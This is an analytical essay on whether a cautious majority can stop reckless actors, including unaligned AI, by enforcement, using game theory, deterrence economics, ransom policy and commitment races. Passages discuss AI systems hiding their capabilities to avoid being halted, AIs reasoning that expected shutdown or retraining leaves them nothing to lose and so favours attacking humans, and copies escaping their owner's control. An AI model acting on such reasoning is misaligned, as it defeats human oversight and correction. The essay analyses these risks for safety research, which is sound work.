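# Can Reckless Strategies Be Stopped by Enforcement Instead of Being Matched?

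## Why can a cautious majority not simply copy a reckless minority?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of it considers a world where this mostly succeeds, so that most powerful AI systems serve people, but a few pursue their own goals or serve someone who does not care what the systems break. The long-run outcome then depends on whether those few can gain ground on everyone else.

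A reckless actor is a person, state, firm or AI system willing to accept destruction, including its own, that others would not. It can therefore gain an advantage in ways that others will not. It can threaten to release a plague unless others give way, use up a resource on which everyone depends, or rush out a technology that might kill everyone. Cautious actors with far more resources can match what the reckless actor does, tolerate it, or form a coalition and stop it. Researchers usually consider matching first, because there is a good argument that a majority able to match its rivals has little to fear.

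Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out that argument and its weak points in his essay *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether humans can then expect about 99% of the future. They can if, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that works about as well. The influence has to be flexible, meaning that humans can decide later what to use it for, because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

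The name "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In certain symmetric games the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make a spare move and then play the second player's winning strategy. Christiano imagines an aligned AI searching for plans by the same procedure as its rival and finding equally good ones, rather than watching the rival and imitating each move.

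### The symmetry argument

Suppose the AI holds 1% of the world's resources and humans hold the rest, divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group pursues influence as effectively as the AI does, none of the hundred players has an advantage, so each can expect 1% of the future, and the human groups together can expect 99%.

Jessica Taylor, whose work Christiano cites for this conclusion, proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In these games, each player chooses an action and receives a non-negative share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The games are symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that, for any whole number k above one, a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players and knows the other side's policy can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown facts about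 the environment turn out to be.

In the proof, the coalition splits into k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side. Each group independently draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the opponents. By symmetry, the opponents and each group expect the same share, so the opponents expect at most 1/k. Setting k at 100 gives the 99% figure. The guarantee cannot go higher in general. A reader of Taylor's post pointed to games in which a coalition with nearly two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize.

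Two conditions in the theorem matter a great deal for reckless strategies. The players' shares always add up to one, so no player can shrink or destroy the prize. The payoffs are also symmetric, so an action that helps one player would help any other player who took it. Taylor raises a further difficulty with copying. In the real world, the right way to gather resources depends on an agent's situation, and it is not obvious how to adapt another agent's policy to a different situation.

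Christiano says the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, provided one then examines the ways it can fail.

### What copies well and what does not

An aligned AI can earn money exactly as an unaligned one would, by trading, investing and building businesses, and the only difference is who receives the proceeds. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of a hedge fund with $1 million that carelessly gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can split the remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that invest as the competitor does, and it should then keep about 90% of the combined wealth. This fails if the competitor hides its methods or if the nine funds lack the engineers to carry them out, though better research and hiring could in principle remove these obstacles.

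Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption can fail. He gives most weight to alignment: if people can build smart AI but cannot align it, the AI benefits only those who happen to share its goals. Institutions with their own agendas pose a similar problem, as does the drift of values between generations. People also need to stay alive, others can talk them out of their values, and some values spread by persuasion more easily than others. Actors with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to cooperate. People also want things other than long-term influence, so an AI that puts everything it has into the future, while humans put in a tenth, could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano includes the odd possibility that much of our impact runs through simulations of civilisations like ours, although he sees no clear way in which that breaks the argument. The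 remaining two ways are recklessness and bargaining whose outcome depends on the parties' values.

A cautious majority may be unable to copy a reckless minority's threats. An AI that cares only about making paperclips, the standard example of an arbitrary goal, could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that humans need. Humans could not make the same threats back if the AI can't get sick and doesn't need those ecosystems. Christiano notes that humans may instead have the advantage, because machines rely on complicated infrastructure. In his bargaining example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get an even split. The majority cannot copy this threat, since carrying it out would destroy what it wants to protect. Christiano has no strong view on how serious the problem is, but could imagine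 it being a big deal. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, is more pessimistic. His *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* describes a small game in which the cautious player does best to surrender before the other side has done anything.

Using up a shared resource is different, because the majority can physically do it too. A fleet that overfishes can provoke every other fleet into overfishing. Copying lets each fleet keep its share of the catch, but the total shrinks until the fish run out.

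A gamble with everyone's survival is easy to copy, but every copy adds to the danger. Such gambles also tempt small actors more than large ones. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a reader's comment on Christiano's essay, describes avoiding extinction as a public good that smaller groups have less reason to contribute to, and they benefit just as much when larger groups do. An actor with 1% of the world's resources keeps whatever it gains from a dangerous shortcut, while 99% of what it risks belongs to others.

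### Ten rounds of gambling

An invented example gives a sense of the sizes involved. A cautious majority holds 99% of the world's resources and doubles its holding every round. A reckless minority holds 1% and triples its holding every round, by a method that carries a 10% risk per round of destroying everything, the minority included. (The doubling and tripling are the growth rates of two rival investment firms in *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*; the risk is an addition.)

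After ten rounds the majority's 99 units have become 99 × 2¹⁰, or 101,376. The minority's single unit has become 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which is 37% of the total. The world survives all ten rounds with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35%.

Suppose the majority copies the minority and runs one gamble of its own each round. It also triples, and keeps its 99% share. But the world now faces two independent 10% risks every round, so its chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.81¹⁰, about 12%. If the majority instead prevents the minority's gamble, both sides double, and neither their shares nor the world's chance of survival changes.

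| What the majority does | World survives | Majority's share if it survives | Survival × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 35% | 63% | 22% |
| Copies the gamble | 12% | 99% | 12% |
| Prevents the gamble | 100% | 99% | 99% |

On the measure in the last column, copying leaves the majority worse off than doing nothing. The 99% in the prevention row is an upper limit because it assumes that stopping the minority takes no resources and never fails. But the gap is wide enough that prevention could still beat both copying and doing nothing, even if it took substantial resources or were unreliable.

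The table treats the majority as one gambler. Taken literally, the symmetry argument would have all 99 groups run their own gambles alongside the minority's, and the chance of surviving a hundred independent 10% risks for even one round is about 1 in 38,000. The ranking of the first two rows also depends on how long the contest lasts. The minority's growth advantage compounds, so from the fifteenth round onwards the majority would do slightly better by copying than by carrying on, although by then both options are worth about 4%.

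This gamble raises the minority's expected share of the future from 1% to about 13% (a 35% chance of holding 37%), so any actor that cares only about its expected share has reason to take it, even if it has no wish to die. Some actors will take it by mistake. In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk that discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that less reflective agents can gain an advantage over careful ones even when their haste is an error by their own standards.

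Christiano thinks that recklessness probably "isn't a big deal", because somebody who sets out to kill everyone is much more likely to succeed than somebody who merely risks it. Fewer people are trying to, but he doubts that they are rare enough to make accidents the larger danger. He says that this depends on present technology and that he could easily be wrong. Even if he is right about extinction, the minority's growth in the worlds that survive is a loss for everyone else, and in the invented example the minority accounts for 37% of what remains. His argument also gives a coalition a reason to police dangerous technology, since competition cannot stop people who want everyone dead either.

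Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defends the assumption in a reply to Dai. He thinks that once people have solved alignment, actors who care about the long run are competing for a nearly fixed stock of cosmic resources, which is close to what Taylor's theorem requires. He allows a few exceptions, including vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state and destroys everything it reaches. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk observes that if anyone could trigger vacuum decay, an agent with very few resources might destroy everything unless there was policing everywhere. So even if the assumption mostly holds, a majority would still have to prevent some acts.

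### Races that all sides would rather end

A coalition does not always need force. Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of contest that writers often conflate. In the first, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative. Two countries that build up arsenals out of fear of each other would both prefer to have smaller arsenals and keep the money. Agreement can solve this, though it may be hard to reach, because nobody wants the waste. In the second, a participant wants the destructive behaviour itself, so the others have nothing to offer it.

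Dai models the wasteful race in a discussion with Greenblatt. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each can spend part of what it owns, and it wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending. A player who spends c while the rival spends d ends up with (0.5 − c) + c/(c + d) galaxies. In equilibrium, each spends 0.25, half of what it has, and they split the second galaxy evenly. Each finishes with 0.75, whereas each would have finished with 1 if they had agreed to split it without a race. Dai uses this to illustrate space colonisation, following the economist Robin Hanson. Matching the rival keeps either side from falling behind, but both lose a quarter of what they could have had.

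Carlsmith illustrates the other kind of contest with "locust" value systems, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximiser would regard that as a waste of material and would gladly sign a treaty against it, whereas a locust that signed would be giving up the thing it values.

The same formula applies if a locust replaces one of the players, a case Dai does not discuss. The locust does not value keeping what it has, so it spends all of its 0.5. The other player's best reply is to spend about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.59 in total. If it copied the locust and spent everything, it would win half of the second galaxy and finish with 0.5.

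Most analysis of AI races between states concerns races that an agreement could end. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that if artificial superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing towards it invites attack by rivals, raises the risk that nobody controls the result and, even with control, concentrates enough power to threaten liberal democracy. The paper calls this situation a trust dilemma, in which all states prefer mutual restraint but have difficulty trusting one another to keep to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a state weighing the expected payoff of racing against the cost of an unaligned superintelligence, using a 15% risk of catastrophe drawn from surveys of researchers. Beyond a certain threshold, self-interest alone favours a moratorium. The paper warns that the surveys carry considerable uncertainty.

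Both papers rely on governments that see a catastrophe as a heavy loss to themselves. A government that gives it little weight never reaches the threshold, and the same comparison favors racing. How much of the problem an agreement can solve therefore depends on who is racing.

Threats and gambles fall somewhere between the arms race and the locust. A blackmailer may not want the world destroyed and may readily sign an agreement, but on terms that reflect the threat. Greenblatt expects negotiation over cosmic resources to be fairly easy because he thinks strongly locust-like values are unlikely. Dai replies that easy negotiation still leaves the majority worse off. In his game, the players reach an efficient outcome and nobody takes a risk, yet the cautious side does worse because only its opponent can credibly threaten to gamble.

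It is unclear how likely real locusts are. Carlsmith concedes that the example is "a little cheat-sy", since he chose the rival's values from the space of all possible values precisely to defeat cooperation, and he takes some comfort that actual competition may never produce such a rival. But he also sees steady pressure toward one, because agents that value power for its own sake tend to accumulate more of it. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80%, and infers that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The 80% is one person's guess about the physics of distant warfare, but an expected loss of that size would still justify a great deal of effort to prevent it.

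### Stopping instead of copying

Carlsmith sees prevention as the standard answer to rivals who want the destruction. The coalition makes sure that such agents never come into existence or never grow strong enough to matter. His examples include bans on creating agents with locust-like values and enforced limits on military build-up and space colonisation, measures he finds frightening. Christiano ends his essay with a similar remedy. He writes that a large coalition need not resort to copying, because a majority can "simply stop a minority from doing something bad". He does not describe how, beyond saying that the answer might be technical or a matter of coordination.

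Enforcement means detecting a forbidden act and then blocking, undoing or punishing it. Each of these steps requires more of a majority than copying does. A group that copies an investment strategy needs to know what works, but a group that enforces a rule has to find out who is breaking it in time to act.

The majority also has to act together. In the proof of Taylor's theorem, the majority's groups choose their moves independently, and the larger side needs no more coordination than the smaller one. Another theorem in her post describes what a majority can achieve by coordinating. In that game, each player picks one of k actions, and the whole prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. A majority that secretly agrees on a random action always wins, and an outsider has only a 1/k chance of guessing it, so with enough actions the majority takes almost everything. Taylor notes that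 any such plan is vulnerable because a small coalition can spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The game is artificial, but policing also depends on coordination. Ninety-nine groups can each earn money separately, but they will stop nobody if each leaves the policing to the others.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AI systems that share resources with humans and grow with whatever they keep. An aligned system gives a fraction x of each unit to humans and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned system gives nothing and keeps 1 minus the sanction it can expect, so it grows faster whenever that sanction is smaller than x. If aligned systems hand over 20% of what they make, enforcement must take at least 20% from misaligned ones on average, or the misaligned ones pull ahead a little in every period. An aligned system cannot close the gap by copying a misaligned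 one, because it would have to stop giving humans anything.

Detection is also difficult in the model. Humans in one of its games would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, so a capable AI gains by appearing weak as long as the benefit outweighs the drawbacks of the disguise and the risk of discovery. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* finds that this holds for aligned systems as well as misaligned ones, so catching an AI hiding its abilities does not show whether it is dangerous.

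After the misconduct, a sanction of this kind takes resources from an offender who still exists and wants to keep them. In the ten-round example, nobody is left to impose it once the gamble has gone wrong. A penalty could help there only if it deterred the minority beforehand or was imposed after a round that everyone happened to survive.

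## Can punishment deter an actor that accepts ruin?

Enforcement usually relies on threats. A government announces a penalty, catches some of the people who break the rule, and expects the penalty to deter the rest. Whether a threat could stop the minority in the ten-round example depends on what it has to lose.

### Expected penalties

In *Crime and Punishment*, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treated offenders as people who weigh costs and benefits like anyone else. In his account, a person commits an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. If p is the probability of conviction, f the penalty and g the gain, someone who is indifferent to risk holds back when p × f exceeds g. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,100 deters such a person from taking 100, and so does a certain loss of 110.

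Catching people takes police, courts and equipment, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best by catching very few of them and punishing those few very heavily. He saw a tendency toward this in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, where harsh sentences went with low odds of capture. The conclusion fails if offenders enjoy risk, because the catch rate then matters more than the severity of the penalty. Becker thought the evidence on seven serious crimes in the United States suggested that offenders do enjoy risk.

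A coalition policing dangerous technology would have good reason to combine light monitoring with the threat of heavy penalties, because this costs less than close monitoring. But the threat deters only offenders who can suffer a heavy penalty.

### Offenders with too little to lose

If an offender can lose at most 50 and keeps what he gains, enforcers cannot deter him from an offence that brings in 100, even if they catch everyone. Lawyers call such a person "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. He gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. Since the company would pay only a small part of the damage, it may build a plant that it should not, and then spend too little on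 safety. The same reasoning applies to any AI developer whose worst accident would cost more than the company is worth.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish offenders who cannot pay from offenders who escape, which earlier writers had tended to treat as one problem. Better detection helps against people who hide, but it does not increase the amount a poor offender can pay.

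Penalising a dangerous act can deter people who have too little to lose to be deterred by a penalty for the harm it causes. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, considers an act that is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. If society penalises only actual harm, the threat deters only people with at least 500 to lose, because 10% of 500 is 50. If it reliably penalises the act itself, whether or not harm follows, the threat deters anyone with at least 50 to lose. When an act risks everyone's survival, only a penalty on the act could be enforced, because nobody would be left to penalise the harm.

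Even an early penalty cannot deter an actor whose position cannot get worse. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a capable AI with its own goals would be in that position from the start. Companies own their AI systems, and a company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80%. A system that understands this already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it, so threatening either as a punishment gives it nothing more to lose. They compare this with capital punishment, which leaves no heavier penalty to deter a worse crime.

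### Punishment and denial

During the Cold War, the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to harm whoever commits an act, from deterrence by denial, which makes the act unlikely to succeed. A threat to bomb an invader's cities deters by punishment, and an army that can hold the border deters by denial.

Denial changes Becker's sum because a failed attempt brings no gain. The offender who has 50 to lose and 100 to gain now expects 100 × (1 − p) − 50 × p, which is negative once the catch rate p passes two thirds. An offender with nothing to lose still has to spend something on the attempt. If it costs 10, the attempt isn't worthwhile at catch rates above 90%. If it costs almost nothing, the actor will keep trying at almost any odds, so the coalition can't rely on discouragement and has to stop the attempts themselves.

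Most states can lose territory, trade and allies, and their leaders can lose office, so the threat of punishment has some effect on them. A leader who expects to fall anyway is closer to Shavell's judgment-proof defendant, who can't pay for all the harm he causes. Fines deter firms only up to their net worth, though Shavell notes that the prospect of prison can influence people whom the loss of their assets would not. None of these punishments deters a lone fanatic who plans to die in the attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual", and only denial, which means making the attack fail, works on them. Denial also works on an AI system that expects its owner to replace it, but it may not deter the system from trying, because the system loses so little by failing that it may accept very poor odds.

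Ordinary law already follows a similar rule. Shavell recommends preventing an act outright when penalties are too weak or offenders too hard to find, as a town does when it fences its reservoir instead of hunting for people who pollute it. But prevention requires the state to know beforehand which acts are dangerous. If it cannot tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, it can prevent threats only by stopping everyone from carrying a gun, and penalising the few who brandish one may work better. Prevention can also be far too expensive, as in Shavell's example of putting a police officer in every car to stop bad driving.

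### How many attempts can get through

A coalition that cannot deter an actor must rely on interdiction, which means stopping the act before it does damage. In the ten-round example, the minority's gamble carries a 10% risk per round of destroying everything. If the coalition stops a fraction c of the gambles in time, the risk falls to 10% × (1 − c) per round, and the world survives ten rounds with probability (1 − 0.1 × (1 − c))¹⁰. With ten such minorities, each gambling once a round, the exponent rises from 10 to 100.

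| Catch rate | Survival with one gambler | Survival with ten gamblers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% |

Against one gambler, the coalition therefore needs a catch rate of about 90% for a 90% chance of survival, and about 99% for a 99% chance. Against ten gamblers, a 99% chance of survival takes a catch rate of about 99.9%. When the remaining risk is small, it is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each gets through, times the chance that one that gets through is fatal. For example, a hundred attempts with a 0.1% miss rate and a 10% chance of being fatal leave a risk of about 1%.

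An imperfect coalition still does much better than none. If it catches 90% of one minority's gambles, about one gamble gets through in ten rounds, and the minority ends with around 1.5% of the world's resources instead of 37%. The majority's chance of survival multiplied by its share of resources is 89%, compared with 22% if it carries on as before.

The number of gamblers could grow, however. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI able to automate cyberattacks, drone attacks or the making of biological weapons would make mass harm much easier to cause, and that attackers would no longer need to recruit sympathetic experts. If attempts rise tenfold, the coalition has to cut its miss rate tenfold to stay equally safe.

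The table assumes that a gambler whom the coalition stops comes back in the next round. Prison can prevent that. If the first catch permanently removes a gambler, a catch rate of 50% gives a 91% chance of survival with one gambler, because he will probably not get many tries. A 99% chance of survival requires a catch rate of about 91% with one gambler, or about 99% with ten. Permanent removal therefore greatly lowers the catch rate needed. It is feasible for individuals but far harder for states, and it may fail against an AI system that has copied itself to machines its owner does not control.

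The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so missing one doesn't make missing the next more likely. Real detection systems can have lasting blind spots. Suppose ten gamblers each make one attempt, and a system catches 99.9% of attempts when it works but has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets every attempt through. The world then survives with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%. Even if the system caught every attempt when it worked, this would rise only to 95%. Adding a second check helps if it fails for different reasons. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of attempts together catch 99%, but they catch only 90% if both miss the same attempts.

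For a given average catch rate, correlated misses are safer than independent ones, because further misses add no harm once one has destroyed the world. If there is a 0.1% chance that the system is blind to all hundred attempts, the chance of destruction is about 0.1%. If each attempt instead has an independent 0.1% chance of being missed, it is about 9.5%. But nobody knows the true average. A coalition would have to estimate it partly from past successes, and a flaw that no attacker has yet found would not show up in that record. An attacker who does find it will keep using it. Copies of one AI system might also all strike on the same day. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best thought of as a single decision-maker.

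### Giving an AI system something to lose

Governments can require people in dangerous trades to have something to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that requiring minimum assets or insurance can improve people's decisions about whether to take up a risky activity and how much care to take in it. The rules can also shut out people with little money who should have been allowed in. They apply only to people who seek permission, and a fanatic has no reason to seek it.

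Salib and Goldstein propose a similar remedy for AI systems. They would let advanced systems make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them, as corporations can. They limit their argument to systems of roughly human ability that plan strategically and have goals that conflict with ours, because people can switch off weaker systems and much stronger ones may need nothing from people.

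The argument begins with a game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. Each cell of the payoff table lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

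If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, but both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and that this order rests on assumptions such as an advantage for whoever attacks. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, including ones where peace is easier to reach.

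Protecting AIs only against the worst treatment, such as deletion, is a fragile solution. Suppose humans promise not to delete a system but still make it work for them, and this moves 1,500 of the 5,000 that humans would gain from a one-sided attack over to the AI. Obeying is now worth 1,500 to the AI, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this works only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000, since the AI needs over 1,000 and humans need over 3,000. The promise is also hard to believe, because whatever humans give up is a loss to them and they could take it back later.

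Trade creates a surplus, so both sides can gain from it. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Salib and Goldstein rely on a very large number of small contracts, which courts can enforce. They do not propose a contract in which each side promises not to destroy the other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. With many small contracts, the future gains from trading become worth more than anything either side could seize by force.

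Suppose trade raises the value of peace in the table from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side and changes nothing else. An AI that expects humans to hold back now does better by holding back too, because 6,000 exceeds 5,000. But if it expects an attack, it should still attack, because 1,000 exceeds zero. Peace is now stable but not guaranteed. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice for each side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If peace were worth 10,000, a probability just over one in six would be enough. On this reading, how much rights can do depends on how large the gains from trade are and how much the two sides already trust each other.

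Rights would also make punishment possible again. An AI that owns property and can pursue its goals has something for a court to take away, so fines can deter it as they deter a company. But an AI with a modest bank balance would have little to lose compared with what it could gain by taking over, which is the judgment-proof problem on a larger scale. The threat of losing future trade would therefore have to provide most of the deterrence.

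A developer could make deals with its own systems without waiting for new legislation. For instance, it could offer computing time to a system that admits to unintended goals. But Salib and Goldstein point out that under present law such contracts are unenforceable at best. The system would have to trust the developer to keep its promise, and the developer would have a reason to use the admission to retrain it.

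Trade might not last if AIs come to do everything better than people can. Salib and Goldstein respond that comparative advantage could sustain it. Suppose an AI earns 1,000 an hour doing research and can do five times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person can. It would still gain by hiring five people for an hour if their wages totaled less than 1,000, because that would free an hour for research. This shows that trade can continue, but not at what price. If the land and energy that people use become worth more to an AI than the work people do, an AI that doesn't care about them would gain by taking those resources instead of hiring anyone.

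AIs could also use their earnings to become powerful enough that they no longer need people. Salib and Goldstein reply that, in cases where rights make any difference, the expected effect is beneficial. This reply is most convincing for a system that would otherwise attack now, and less convincing for one that is too weak to win yet and would benefit from a few peaceful years to grow stronger.

The ten-round example gives a rough idea of how large a share of the future the coalition would have to offer the minority to stop gambling. Unopposed gambling raises the minority's expected share from 1% to about 13%, so a minority that cares only about its expected share would want more than 13% to stop. If the coalition catches 90% of the gambles, gambling gives the minority an expected share of only about 1.4%, and an offer slightly above that should be enough. If the minority also loses that round's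 growth whenever it is caught, gambling leaves it with less than its original 1% once the catch rate passes about 41%, and the coalition need not offer anything. Good enforcement thus greatly reduces the offer needed, provided the minority wants a share of the future. No offer of this kind would satisfy an actor that wants the destruction itself.

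## Can threats be stopped without paying or threatening back?

In Christiano's bargaining example, a 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of it. If the other 99% pay, they keep 50 of their 99 units. If they refuse, and the minority carries out its threat with probability q, they keep 99 × (1 − q) on average. Refusing is better than paying when q is below about 49.5%.

Suppose q is 60%. Refusing is then worth about 40, so the majority does better to pay. But it may be able to disable the threat, for instance by seizing a weapon or vaccinating people against a plague. If this works half the time, the chance of destruction falls to 30% and refusing is worth about 69. With q at 60%, refusing beats paying if the attempt works at least 18% of the time. Against a minority that is certain to act, it would have to work slightly more than half the time.

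The majority can do better still if it learns before the deadline whether the attempt has worked, because it can then pay only when it has to.

| What the majority does when q is 60% | Units it keeps on average |
|---|---|
| Refuses | 40 |
| Pays | 50 |
| Refuses, and disables the weapon half the time | 69 |
| Tries to disable the weapon, and pays if that fails | 75 |

The best policy against a single threat is to fight and keep the ransom ready, but other people can see the ransom.

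### Paying for the next threat

A minority that has received half the world still has its weapon, and it can demand half of what is left. Other groups can see that the method works. If the majority gives in three times, its 99 units shrink to 50, then 25, then 12.5.

The case for refusing on principle depends mostly on whether refusal deters later threats. If it deters nobody, the majority has to survive all three threats, and refusing each time beats paying each time only when q is below about 50%, much as before. If a single refusal ends the series, refusing is better for any q up to about 87%.

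Suppose the minority cares only about its share and will really destroy the world, including its own unit, if the majority refuses to pay. It still gains from making the threat if it thinks the majority is more than 2% likely to pay, since a 2% chance of 50 units is worth the one unit it risks. A promise to refuse therefore has to be almost completely believable to deter such a minority. A bluffer, who would back down, loses nothing by making the threat. If the coalition outlawed such threats and took the unit of anyone who made one, a bluffer would also gain only if it thought the majority was more than 2% likely to pay.

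### Do kidnappers respond to refusal?

Governments have refused kidnappers' demands for decades. The United States traces its policy of making no concessions to 1973, when the Black September group seized hostages in Khartoum and murdered the American ambassador and his deputy.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, sorted countries into three groups by how often they granted concessions. They then estimated how the rate of kidnappings responded to kidnappers' successes in negotiation, using a model that allows the rate to change abruptly between periods. These successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. Brandt and Sandler (2009), in *Hostage taking*, compared the effects of successful negotiations, violent endings and deaths,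 and found that past concessions did the most to generate later kidnappings.

Other researchers doubt that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews research he led in the 1970s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His team compared governments with different negotiating policies and found little correlation between policy and later kidnappings. He suggests that kidnappers may not know about the American policy, may not believe it, or may want something else, such as publicity or a shield against military attack. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American hostages since 2001, compared with 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. The think tank sees no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken, and attributes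 most kidnappings to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

Researchers disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Counting victims by nationality doesn't show how many Americans kidnappers would have taken if Washington had paid. Sandler makes this point in a university press release, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016), arguing that Americans will be the main target whatever their government does, but that paying would make things worse. (He gives 84 American victims since 2001, far below New America's 225, so the two counts evidently cover different cases.) His own estimates follow kidnappings over time, which comes closer to measuring the effect of paying. But a group strong enough to win concessions may also be strong enough to kidnap more people, in which case some of the effect his model attributes to concessions could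 be due to the group's strength.

The harm from refusing to pay is clearer. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten of their hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. A government that refuses to pay gives up some current hostages to protect an uncertain number of future ones.

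Governments also undermine their own policies. The United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. Most European governments deny paying, but *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an opinion article against strict refusal, cites a 2014 New York Times investigation which found that these governments had helped al-Qaeda and its affiliates collect at least $125 million in ransoms. Since the same groups kidnap people of many nationalities, a payment by one government can fund the kidnapping of another's citizens. One country refusing alone therefore tests only a weak version of what a coalition could do by refusing together.

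Jenkins thinks the fate of the kidnappers matters most. He finds that kidnappings decline where the authorities catch the kidnappers, punish them severely and destroy their gangs. Brandt and colleagues find that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. Both could be right if a group can replace members who are killed but cannot survive being broken up. In the example, this favours disabling the weapon over paying or refusing.

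### Banning the payment

A government can also forbid victims to pay. Victims usually have something to lose, so a penalty can deter them from paying even when it cannot deter the threatener.

Italy passed a law in 1991 that lets the authorities freeze the assets of a kidnap victim's family, so that relatives cannot raise a ransom. Kidnapping for ransom, which had been common in Italy in the 1970s and 1980s, later became rare. The police were also getting better at catching kidnappers, so it is hard to know how much the freeze contributed. The freeze also gave families a reason to hide a kidnapping from the police and pay through friends.

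Some governments are now trying the same remedy against ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 barred state and local agencies from paying. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to bar public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying. The measures are recent and criminals can still target victims they don't cover, so these bans are weak evidence about what a complete ban would do.

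A ban on paying needs an authority above the victim to enforce it. A state can stop a family from paying a ransom, but no authority stands above a coalition of most of the world. If the threat is to destroy everything, that coalition can only bind itself not to pay.

The kidnapping evidence is a poor guide to that case for another reason. A government survives refusing a kidnapper, and its next refusal is more believable. But if a majority refuses a world-destroying threat and the threat is carried out, the majority never gets to use its reputation, so its refusal has to be believed the first time. The evidence applies better to smaller threats that an AI system could make repeatedly, such as shutting down one hospital's computers after another.

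### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless they care enough about their reputation.

When two such agents meet, whoever commits first has the advantage. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other can now only swerve or crash. A potential victim can likewise commit, before anyone threatens it, to never giving in.

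A policy of refusal can therefore fail. Suppose the minority has already wired its weapon to go off unless it receives half the world, and cannot undo the wiring. Refusing now leaves the majority with nothing, while giving in leaves it with 50. An earlier commitment to refuse would have helped only if the minority had known about it when it wired the weapon. Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to what each side has learned about the other when it commits, rather than to clock time. If the minority commits without looking at the majority's policy, that policy cannot influence its decision.

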